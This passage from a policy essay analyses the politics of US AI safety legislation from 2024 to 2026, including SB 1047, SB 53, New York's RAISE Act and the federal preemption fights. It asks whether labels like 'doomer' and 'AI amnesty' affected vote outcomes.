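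Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The main examples of critical harm were mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were.

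The state attorney general would enforce these requirements. In the June version, the maximum fine was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that organized the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit concerned with concentrated economic power. The nonprofit wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the safety camp, cited anonymous supporters of the bill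 in reporting that someone seemed to have made a deal to combine CalCompute with the safety groups' demands. If so, the bill's first alliance outside the safety camp came from an ordinary legislative bargain that didn't require any group to adopt another's name or worldview.

### The votes

The bill passed easily each time it reached the floor. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a record of every action on the bill, gives the official counts. (Wiener's press releases from August are one vote off for both chambers.)

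| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against | Needed to pass | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate, first passage | 32 | 1 | 21 | 11 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 | 41 | 7 |
| August 29 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

California bills need a majority of all the seats in a chamber, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. By the vote count set out earlier, a hostile label could have defeated the bill only by reducing its support by a net 12 votes in the Senate in May, or by a net eight in the Assembly. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that seven senators didn't vote, so the 32 to 1 Senate vote overstates the bill's support.

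Opposition to SB 1047 grew over the summer. The bill cleared its Assembly committees by 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in July and 11 to 3 in August. In the Senate it lost only two yes votes between May and August, but the noes rose from one to nine. Most of the new noes must have come from senators who had not voted in May, probably Republicans. In a committee vote on May 16, all five Democrats present voted yes and both Republicans declined to vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

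Party affiliation explains this pattern well enough. Labels may have helped persuade some Republicans to vote no rather than abstain, but two Assembly Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted yes when opponents were using the labels most.

Overriding the veto of SB 1047 would have required two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold, but was six short in the Assembly, where 15 members did not vote. Even if a label kept six of those 15 from voting yes, and so kept the Assembly below the threshold, this made no practical difference, because the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979. If a label did defeat SB 1047, it must have done so by influencing Governor Gavin Newsom's decision to veto it.

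### Who was on each side

In the spring of 2024, CalMatters' *SB 1047* listed about forty supporters of the bill, largely AI safety research groups and small technology companies, plus a few outsiders such as an ironworkers' council. Higher Ground Labs, the progressive fund that helped launch Kate Gage's institute, also supported it. Nine trade associations were opposed. By September, both sides included a much wider range of groups.

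| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, on balance; Notion; Imbue | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies | Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun |
| Investors and business groups | Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Ron Conway, California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet |
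| Unions and advocacy groups | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the state labor federation, the National Organization for Women, ParentsTogether | Alliance for the Future |
| Politicians | Coauthors Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, all Democrats in Congress; Jay Obernolte, a Republican in Congress |

The bill's supporters did not need to agree about the risk of extinction from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor was mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. Economic Security California Action complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud computing that everyone else had to rent. According to Longterm Wiki, two former Pentagon officials, Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber, also endorsed the bill, presumably for different reasons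 from the actors' union.

The bill gained new backers with different reasons, as one would expect if a common enemy such as "Big Tech" were holding the coalition together. The backers' own interests also explain most of this support. Actors, who had been on strike over AI the year before, would probably have supported a bill against AI companies whatever its sponsors called their opponents. Support widened during the months when opponents were calling the bill a doomer project, and the label did not deter the unions.

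Anthropic is the best example of a company that changed its position because the bill's text changed. Dario Amodei said in June that such a law would be premature. Wiener accepted many of the company's requests in August, and Anthropic then came to see the bill as good on balance, although people were still using the same labels for its sponsors.

### "EA just doing EA things"

In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, published in *Fortune* on July 15, Goldman (2024) wrote that the fight could look like a clash between "doomers" and "accelerationists", which she thought made it seem less serious than it was. She quoted Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, who had posted "EA just doing EA things" about a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism. Wiener told her, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," and compared the two sides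 to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

The insults got harsher in August. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, written for the newsletter From the New World after that month's amendments, accused the bill of serving "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. The newsletter's author also ran Alliance for the Future, a group on the right-hand side of the table. After the veto, the newsletter named Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as donors. Bankman-Fried, once effective altruism's most famous patron, was by then in prison for fraud, which made an association with the movement much more embarrassing than before.

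Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the most detailed version of the charge, also in August, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, nearly all the groups working on AI policy "were led by doomers", and that legislators listened to them because nobody else had shown up. He thought the doomers soon had to compete with other experts in Washington but lived in a "doomer echo chamber" in Sacramento. He also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a start-up that might sell compliance services under the law, so he was in effect calling the bill's supporters both Baptists and bootleggers, in Andreessen's terms. Hendrycks said he would divest.

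Supporters also had names for their opponents, most of them about money. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". Senator Scott Wiener's office published her statement with his own in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Transformer published a piece titled *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. According to Ball, Wiener dismissed the opposition as a handful of billionaire accelerationists.

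Each side said the other was a front for billionaires, and each could name billionaires on the other side. "Billionaire" is also the only label in these exchanges that voters would understand without explanation. "EA" means nothing to most people, so it is unlikely to have moved public opinion in California. Astral Codex Ten reports that opponents and supporters eventually agreed on the wording of a poll question about the bill, and that Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%.

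Ball changed his vocabulary the day after the veto. His *What Comes After SB 1047?*, in Hyperdimensional, did not mention doomers. He now called the bill's backers the AI safety movement, described them as "pro-science, techno-optimist" and long-term friends of progress, and urged them to break the bill into smaller pieces and try again. He worried that they might instead make an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, as one effective altruist had just proposed on X. During the fight over the bill, it had suited him to set its backers apart from everyone else in technology, but a friendlier name was more useful for keeping them out of a larger coalition.

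### The case against the bill

Calling the sponsors doomers was never the whole of the opponents' argument, and some of their objections were good.

The most serious objection concerned liability. The bill could make the original developer of a released AI model answerable for what other people did after building on it and modifying it. From the New World compared this to punishing a carmaker because a customer had mounted a machine gun on the roof. Wiener replied in a July letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or limit the risk, and a catastrophe then followed. The June text gave the attorney general broader power, including the power to seek court orders before any harm was done. Wiener's description became more accurate in August, when he removed the power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to KQED's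 *California Blinks*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the final bill as allowing the state to act over harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The problem was worse for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Fei-Fei Li wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development. She was wrong about that provision, which applied only to copies that the developer still controlled. But critics were right about a related problem, which the Assembly committee identified even though it strongly supported the bill. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until somebody else had trained it further using about a third of the computing set as the threshold for a covered model. The committee noted that a model's behavior can start to change after further training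 on roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. GPT-4 had reportedly learned from 13 trillion. A developer would have had to guarantee that its model stayed safe through an enormous amount of tampering, and the committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Wiener later added a cost limit of $10 million for further training, but people can still do a lot of damage with less than that.

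Critics also attacked the threshold of 10^26 operations. Lofgren called the bill's thresholds arbitrary and said this one had "little evidentiary basis." The committee again conceded much of the point. It thought that smaller models might one day be capable of critical harm and that models above the threshold might turn out harmless, so it allowed the state to revise the number from 2027. Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses, such as fake pornography of real people, rather than the models themselves. That approach is sensible for fake pornography but does much less about a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon, since he is already breaking the law.

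Some opponents said that the bill would help the biggest developers by burdening their smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten argues that the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta proved this wrong. Their opposition does make a plot by the big companies very unlikely, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because a rule can burden a large company and still hurt a small one more.

Other opponents exaggerated. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. At the time, the bill required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so executives could have been prosecuted for lying but not for failing to foresee misuse. In August, Wiener dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have enforced the rules. From the New World complained that he had only renamed the division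 as a board, but the June version already had both, and Wiener kept only the board. He also tightened the bill by moving the start of compulsory outside audits up from 2028 to 2026.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) used none of the labels in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He called the bill "well-intentioned", agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones could be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

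Few people believed Newsom's objection that SB 1047 regulated only the largest models. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held this view, since opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small models alone. Wiener remarked that by the governor's account the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough. Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later is better evidence that he didn't hold the view. That law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If he had thought it dangerous to regulate only the biggest developers, he would have had more reason to veto SB 53.

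One part of Newsom's veto message does echo the bill's opponents. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". Earlier in September, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said that he couldn't solve for everything. Democrats on the House science committee had likewise complained that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones. From the New World had called the sponsors' fears "baseless" and "non-empirical" while also using the phrase "Doomer billionaires". One could argue that the idea behind the insult reached Newsom after politer people had rephrased it. By then it was a way of framing the risks, no longer a label for people, and it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of effective altruists. AI ethics researchers,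 who were also critical of Silicon Valley's investors, had been saying much the same about extinction since 2023.

The explanations that supporters prefer have more evidence. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, lobbied against the bill. He had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and had organized other technology executives to oppose the recall. Astral Codex Ten got much of its story from people who had just lost, and Transformer's piece is an editorial, so both had reasons to prefer a story about money. The hiring and the donation are real, but nobody has shown that either changed Newsom's mind. Conway's influence also can't be the whole explanation, since the unions and actors who supported the bill were powerful in California too.

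Newsom's political ambitions are a plausible motive for the veto, but that is nearly impossible to test. KQED reported speculation that he was eyeing national office and didn't want to make enemies in the AI industry. It also quoted Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, who suggested that politicians who can't judge a technical bill themselves, and hear many industry voices calling it dangerous, may find a veto the safer choice. If so, Newsom was following cues from Pelosi, Google and Stanford professors that would have worked just as well without the label "doomer".

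A bill with quite different supporters ran into similar trouble that summer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, had proposed it to prevent discrimination by AI systems in housing, finance, insurance and health care. It belonged to the ethics camp's agenda, so the "doomer" label didn't fit it. It also drew lobbying, and she withdrew it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session, by his own count. Most dealt with narrower problems such as deepfakes and asked much less of the companies that build the models.

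The legislators who voted for SB 1047 had, if anything, been told about doom more openly than the public was. The Assembly committee's analysis opens with a letter from AI company employees that mentions human extinction, and it recommends the bill as a framework for dealing with that danger. The committee passed the bill with no votes against. Searching the transcripts of the floor debates for "doomer" would be a better test of whether the word swayed legislators in August than the press coverage.

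### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a working group on frontier models. The bill's supporters were scornful, partly because Fei-Fei Li, one of its best-known critics, was to help lead the group. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those disclosures, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of dangerous incidents. A few weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. Until then the bill had covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute.

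| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
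| Largest fine | A share of the cost of training, so at least $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Wiener's second bill covered much of the same subject matter as the first but left out nearly everything that could have cost a developer serious money. Before the final votes, he also removed an earlier draft's requirement for audits starting in 2030.

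Several AI companies were more favorable to SB 53 than they had been to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright in September 2025, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI, which had openly opposed SB 1047, asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or European arrangements as complying with California's, and welcomed the law after he signed it. Andreessen Horowitz still objected, mainly to states regulating AI at all. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That vote, like the 32 to 1 vote on SB 1047 a year earlier, took place before the important amendments.

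In California, the labelling seems to have been weaker around the second bill. There was no second campaign of open letters from hundreds of start-ups. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, but the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the sponsor that opponents had most often tied to effective altruism and Hendrycks. Wiener also sounded different, using language that an accelerationist could have used. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes him as wanting to "boost trust" in AI, and to "accelerate" and "democratize" its development.

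Nationally, however, the "doomer" label was more prominent than ever. In 2024 newsletter writers and investors had used such language, but a month before Newsom signed SB 53, Trump's adviser David Sacks posted his attack on "Doomer narratives". Some opponents also questioned the supporters' motives in other ways. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for Encode who had worked on both bills, said in October that OpenAI had subpoenaed him in its legal fight with Elon Musk and had asked for his messages about SB 53.

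This comparison favors the view that the labels accompanied the result without causing it. The second bill had the same author, the same goal and two of the same sponsors, and by then the insult had spread to the White House. The bill still became law once it no longer threatened companies with liability. The donors were still there too, so if Newsom was simply obeying them, they must have let him sign, most likely because the law no longer burdened them enough to be worth fighting.

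Still, too much changed at once to be sure what effect the labels had. The labelling of 2024 may have helped persuade Wiener to drop a sponsor, seek political cover from experts and talk about trust. If so, it changed the coalition's membership and the bill's text without costing a vote, so roll calls would not show its effect. But Wiener had a simpler reason to rewrite the bill. The governor had vetoed the last one, and the governor's own experts had just said what they would accept.

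### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar course in a single year. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The version that passed was in some ways a smaller SB 1047, without the audits or the shutdown requirement. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train had to write safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

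Those margins were large enough to override a veto, but New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, could get changes without one, because governors there often agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it early the next year. Technology companies and investors lobbied her through the autumn, and she proposed replacing most of the text with California's. In December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, she signed it on terms close to SB 53. The deal dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office to oversee developers.

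Opponents of New York's RAISE Act also called it a doomer bill, though it never became a national dispute as SB 1047 had. The governors of both states still ended up with similar rules, which the largest AI companies had already said they could accept. This suggests that the label was not what defeated SB 1047. If it had been, the quieter fight in New York should have produced a stronger law.

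## The fight over blocking state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While Scott Wiener was rewriting SB 53 in the early summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress came within a vote or two of stopping states from enforcing any such law. This time the side that wanted regulation had the more memorable insult, "AI amnesty". The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. If a name has ever built a coalition in American AI politics, "AI amnesty" is the most likely example.

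### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the conservative-leaning R Street Institute, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in a 2024 paper. The institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* traces the idea to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred certain state taxes on the internet. Congress kept extending that ban and made it permanent in 2016, so opponents of the AI moratorium had some reason to doubt that it would end.

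In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The ban, as quoted by RedState (2025), covered nearly any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to strike it on May 14 and called it a "giveaway to big tech", according to the law firm DLA Piper. He failed, and the House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

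That vote is nearly useless as a measure of support for the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted in June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, 215 to 214.

In the Senate, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions mainly unrelated to the budget out of bills that pass by this simple-majority route. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund. Supporters now called the ban a "temporary pause". Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text also endangered $42.5 billion in broadband money, which Cruz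 denied, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among the first Republicans to criticize the provision. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) reports that it would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The second exemption was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed to stop AI from copying singers' voices.

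Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later. On Monday night she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole section, and the Senate adopted it shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Even Cruz voted for the amendment. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill anyway and had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a report for The Verge, Nguyen followed the vote count through the night. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, and a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill.

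| Stage | Republicans against the moratorium | Votes to remove it, with all 47 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| While the deal held | Josh Hawley, Rand Paul | 49, not enough |
| Blackburn withdraws | Blackburn as well | 50, a tie |
| Susan Collins joins the amendment | Collins as well | 51, enough |
| Roll call | 52 of 53 | 99 |

Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. If Johnson was certain to vote that way, Blackburn's change of mind was enough by itself to decide the result. With or without Johnson, the vote depended on one or two senators, so a label could have decided it by swaying very few people. Nearly fifty other senators joined a side that had already won.

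### "AI amnesty"

Nobody seems to have established who coined the phrase "AI amnesty". On May 12 the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against big technology companies, called the moratorium a "massive handout". On June 23 Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, told viewers of Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast that the government had long given companies such as Google and Amazon "antitrust amnesty". By June 30 both Davis and the Tech Oversight Project were using "AI amnesty".

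"Amnesty" was a clever choice of word for a Republican audience. Opponents of immigration reform have attacked bills as "amnesty" ever since a 1986 law gave legal status to millions of people who were in the country illegally. Unlike "moratorium", the word implies that somebody has done wrong and is about to get away with it.

"AI amnesty" is a frame, since it describes a provision and not a group. But it implies that someone has done wrong, and Davis named the offenders as "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". "Big Tech" is the movement label here, although the companies it covers don't regard themselves as a movement. Many Republicans had resented them since the pandemic for removing social media posts. Thierer told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference (*How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*). He was on the losing side, so he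 had no reason to overstate the effect of the winners' slogan.

Nguyen's report has the fullest account of the June 30 campaign. Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m., told him the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the first hour of his show. Bannon had thought the matter was settled. He, Davis and their guests spent hours on air attacking the "AI amnesty" and telling viewers to call their senators. Bannon says he also called Blackburn that morning, told her that his audience loved her and promised as many calls and texts as she needed. At about 6 p.m. he announced that she would vote no, two hours before she confirmed it.

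Davis claimed afterward that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, an average of 90 contacts per senator. A Senate office would notice that many, but it isn't a large number, and it's unclear from the total how many of the people lived in states whose senators were undecided.

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely the work of Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, gave much the same account as the two men. A spokesperson for Blackburn denied that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. Everyone had a motive. Bannon and Davis wanted the credit, Blackburn did not want to seem easily pushed around by a podcaster, and lobbyists find it more comfortable to blame a loss on a mob than on flawed drafting.

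### What else moved the senators

The compromise protected state child safety laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A coalition of more than 130 organizations pointed out that laws written to deal with algorithms burden them by design, so the exceptions might protect very little. Cantwell's staff included the coalition's letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

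Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives an important role to a legal analysis. On the Sunday night, LawAI, a legal research group, found that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and on Monday advocacy groups passed its analysis to the Senate's leaders. Blackburn had reportedly made the deal partly to help her Kids Online Safety Act get past Cruz's committee. If she came to believe that the text would not protect children, she had a good reason to withdraw, regardless of what callers were complaining about.

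Blackburn also had to consider Tennessee politics. The state's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had joined her and Cantwell on June 18 to discuss the moratorium, and he praised her afterward. A few weeks later she announced that she was running for governor, an office the moratorium would have weakened. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the moratorium. They had their own powers to defend, so they probably didn't need a slogan to persuade them.

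Others had more personal reasons. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote to lawmakers that a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The longshore workers' union feared automation at the ports, and a highway safety group wanted states to keep their rules on self-driving cars. The AFL-CIO complained that the compromise still left workers exposed for five years (*Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban*).

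These groups had little in common except a target, a pattern that Maarten Hajer's theory of discourse coalitions predicts. For example, a Senate Commerce Committee page critical of the compromise places a joint quotation from Bannon and Davis about a "semi-truck sized" loophole next to one from Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded. Quoting Bannon would normally hurt a Democratic senator politically, but Cantwell's side evidently thought the benefit was greater in a fight against Big Tech.

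Cruz tried to label the coalition differently. He blamed China, Gavin Newsom, the leader of a teachers' union, and "radical left-wing groups" who he said wanted states to mandate "woke AI". This label might have worked against a purely Democratic campaign, but it was hard to apply to Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary. Brown and O'Brien's list of those he blamed does not include doomers, although Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which belong to the safety camp or work closely with it, had campaigned hard against the moratorium.

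The most important factor in the small hours may have been that Trump did not publicly endorse the compromise. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had privately called it "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected a public endorsement at about 1 a.m., which would have given nervous Republicans political cover to vote for the moratorium. Davis says he had urged the president and his staff to stay out of it, against pressure from David Sacks and Howard Lutnick. If so, his messages to the White House probably mattered more than his listeners' calls to the Senate.

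A writer at Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws like California's SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's deal supports this, because she agreed to block state laws on most subjects, including extreme risks, for five years in return for what she took to be protection for children and musicians. The safety camp won because its allies cared about issues other than extreme risks.

Most of the coalition formed before the phrase "AI amnesty" caught on. The attorneys general and governors had already written their letters, and Hawley had vowed on Bannon's podcast a week earlier to get the provision out, as Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Hostility to Big Tech, which is much older than the phrase, did help people with different reasons for opposing the provision work together, which gives some support to the idea that a common enemy enables a coalition. At most, "AI amnesty" helped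 make it safe for one senator to return to the position she had held a few days before.

### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. News of this first appeared on November 17, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group. Trump publicly backed the idea this time, which gave wavering Republicans the cue they had lacked in July.

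It made surprisingly little difference. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called "sneaking it into the defense bill" an insult to voters, and Sanders again demanded that Congress drop the measure, according to Fortune (2025). Bannon said that people who wanted a license to do nails faced more regulation than the AI companies, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Hawley replied that the provision was terrible and should stay out, Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025) reported.

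JD Vance argued that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) treats this as a sign of "creeping polarization", in which Republicans would reflexively take the opposite side from Democrats. Vance's partisan label for the states that regulate AI had the same weakness as Cruz's list, because Republican-led Florida, Texas, Utah and Tennessee had AI laws or wanted them.

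The defense bill was also a harder route than the budget bill because it needed 60 votes in the Senate. With 53 Republicans, the leaders would have needed at least seven Democrats, and ten if Hawley, Paul and Blackburn held out. UnHerd (2025) was still mentioning "AI amnesty" that month, but the label doesn't seem to have caused this second failure, which the vote count is enough to explain.

Much of the appeal of an executive order is that it doesn't require a coalition. On December 11 Trump signed one that told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most onerous, threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and asked for a draft of a federal law to override them. Issue One, a group that works on money in politics, said the order targeted "nearly every existing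 state AI consumer protection law". That is too sweeping, since Trump asked that the draft not override state laws on child safety, among others. Only Congress or the courts, not the president, can cancel a state law, and the government must win its lawsuits one by one.

The order did little to deter state legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that more of them were regulating AI six months after it was issued.

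### From amnesty to a bargain

Bannon and Davis also attacked the executive order, according to The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog fiercely opposed to Sacks. Yet that same month both endorsed a bill from Blackburn that would set a single national standard. She gave the bill an openly partisan name, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), her office promoted her with a quote from Bannon crediting her with defeating "the AI amnesty push", although she had briefly agreed to a version of the amnesty herself.

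Davis later explained the shift on *War Room*. South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* quotes him as saying that the technology companies had originally wanted "total amnesty", with no federal rules and no accountability. A federal law with safeguards would not be amnesty in that sense. The word "amnesty" had helped to defeat preemption, but it also left the people who used it free to accept preemption later. A slogan about states' rights would have made that much harder.

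Democrats and unions objected for a different reason, that states should be free to go further than Washington. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, had pointed out the problem after the July vote, saying it was easy to agree on "what we don't want" and harder to agree on what to want instead.

The White House started to bargain with the groups that had deserted it. In June 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials were offering Congress the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses, in exchange for blocking state AI laws. Free speech groups objected. The administration was offering parents and musicians laws they wanted, which suggests that it blamed its defeat on their unmet demands and regarded the name-calling as a side issue.

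The most serious attempt at a federal framework came the same month. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had opposed SB 1047, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, would undergo audits twice a year.

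| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| State laws affected | Nearly all laws on AI | Most, with uncertain exceptions for child safety and likenesses | Laws on the development of AI |
| New federal duties for AI companies | None | None | Audits twice a year |

Each version restricted the states less than the one before, and the last offered them something in return, but the reaction was still hostile. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates objected and that House Democrats rejected the plan within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about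 "dangers of advanced AI".

A bill with compulsory audits would be hard to call an amnesty, but its opponents had reasons to oppose it without that label. Unions had an interest in state laws that protect jobs. Safety groups had just won laws in California and New York, which a freeze on regulating AI development would probably suspend. Bills with similar interests behind them had similar outcomes under different names, as one would expect if labels accompany outcomes without affecting them.

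### Calls to slow down

The populist right moved toward a demand that people used to associate with doomers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before their release. Bannon told reporters that testing and government approval must be mandatory.

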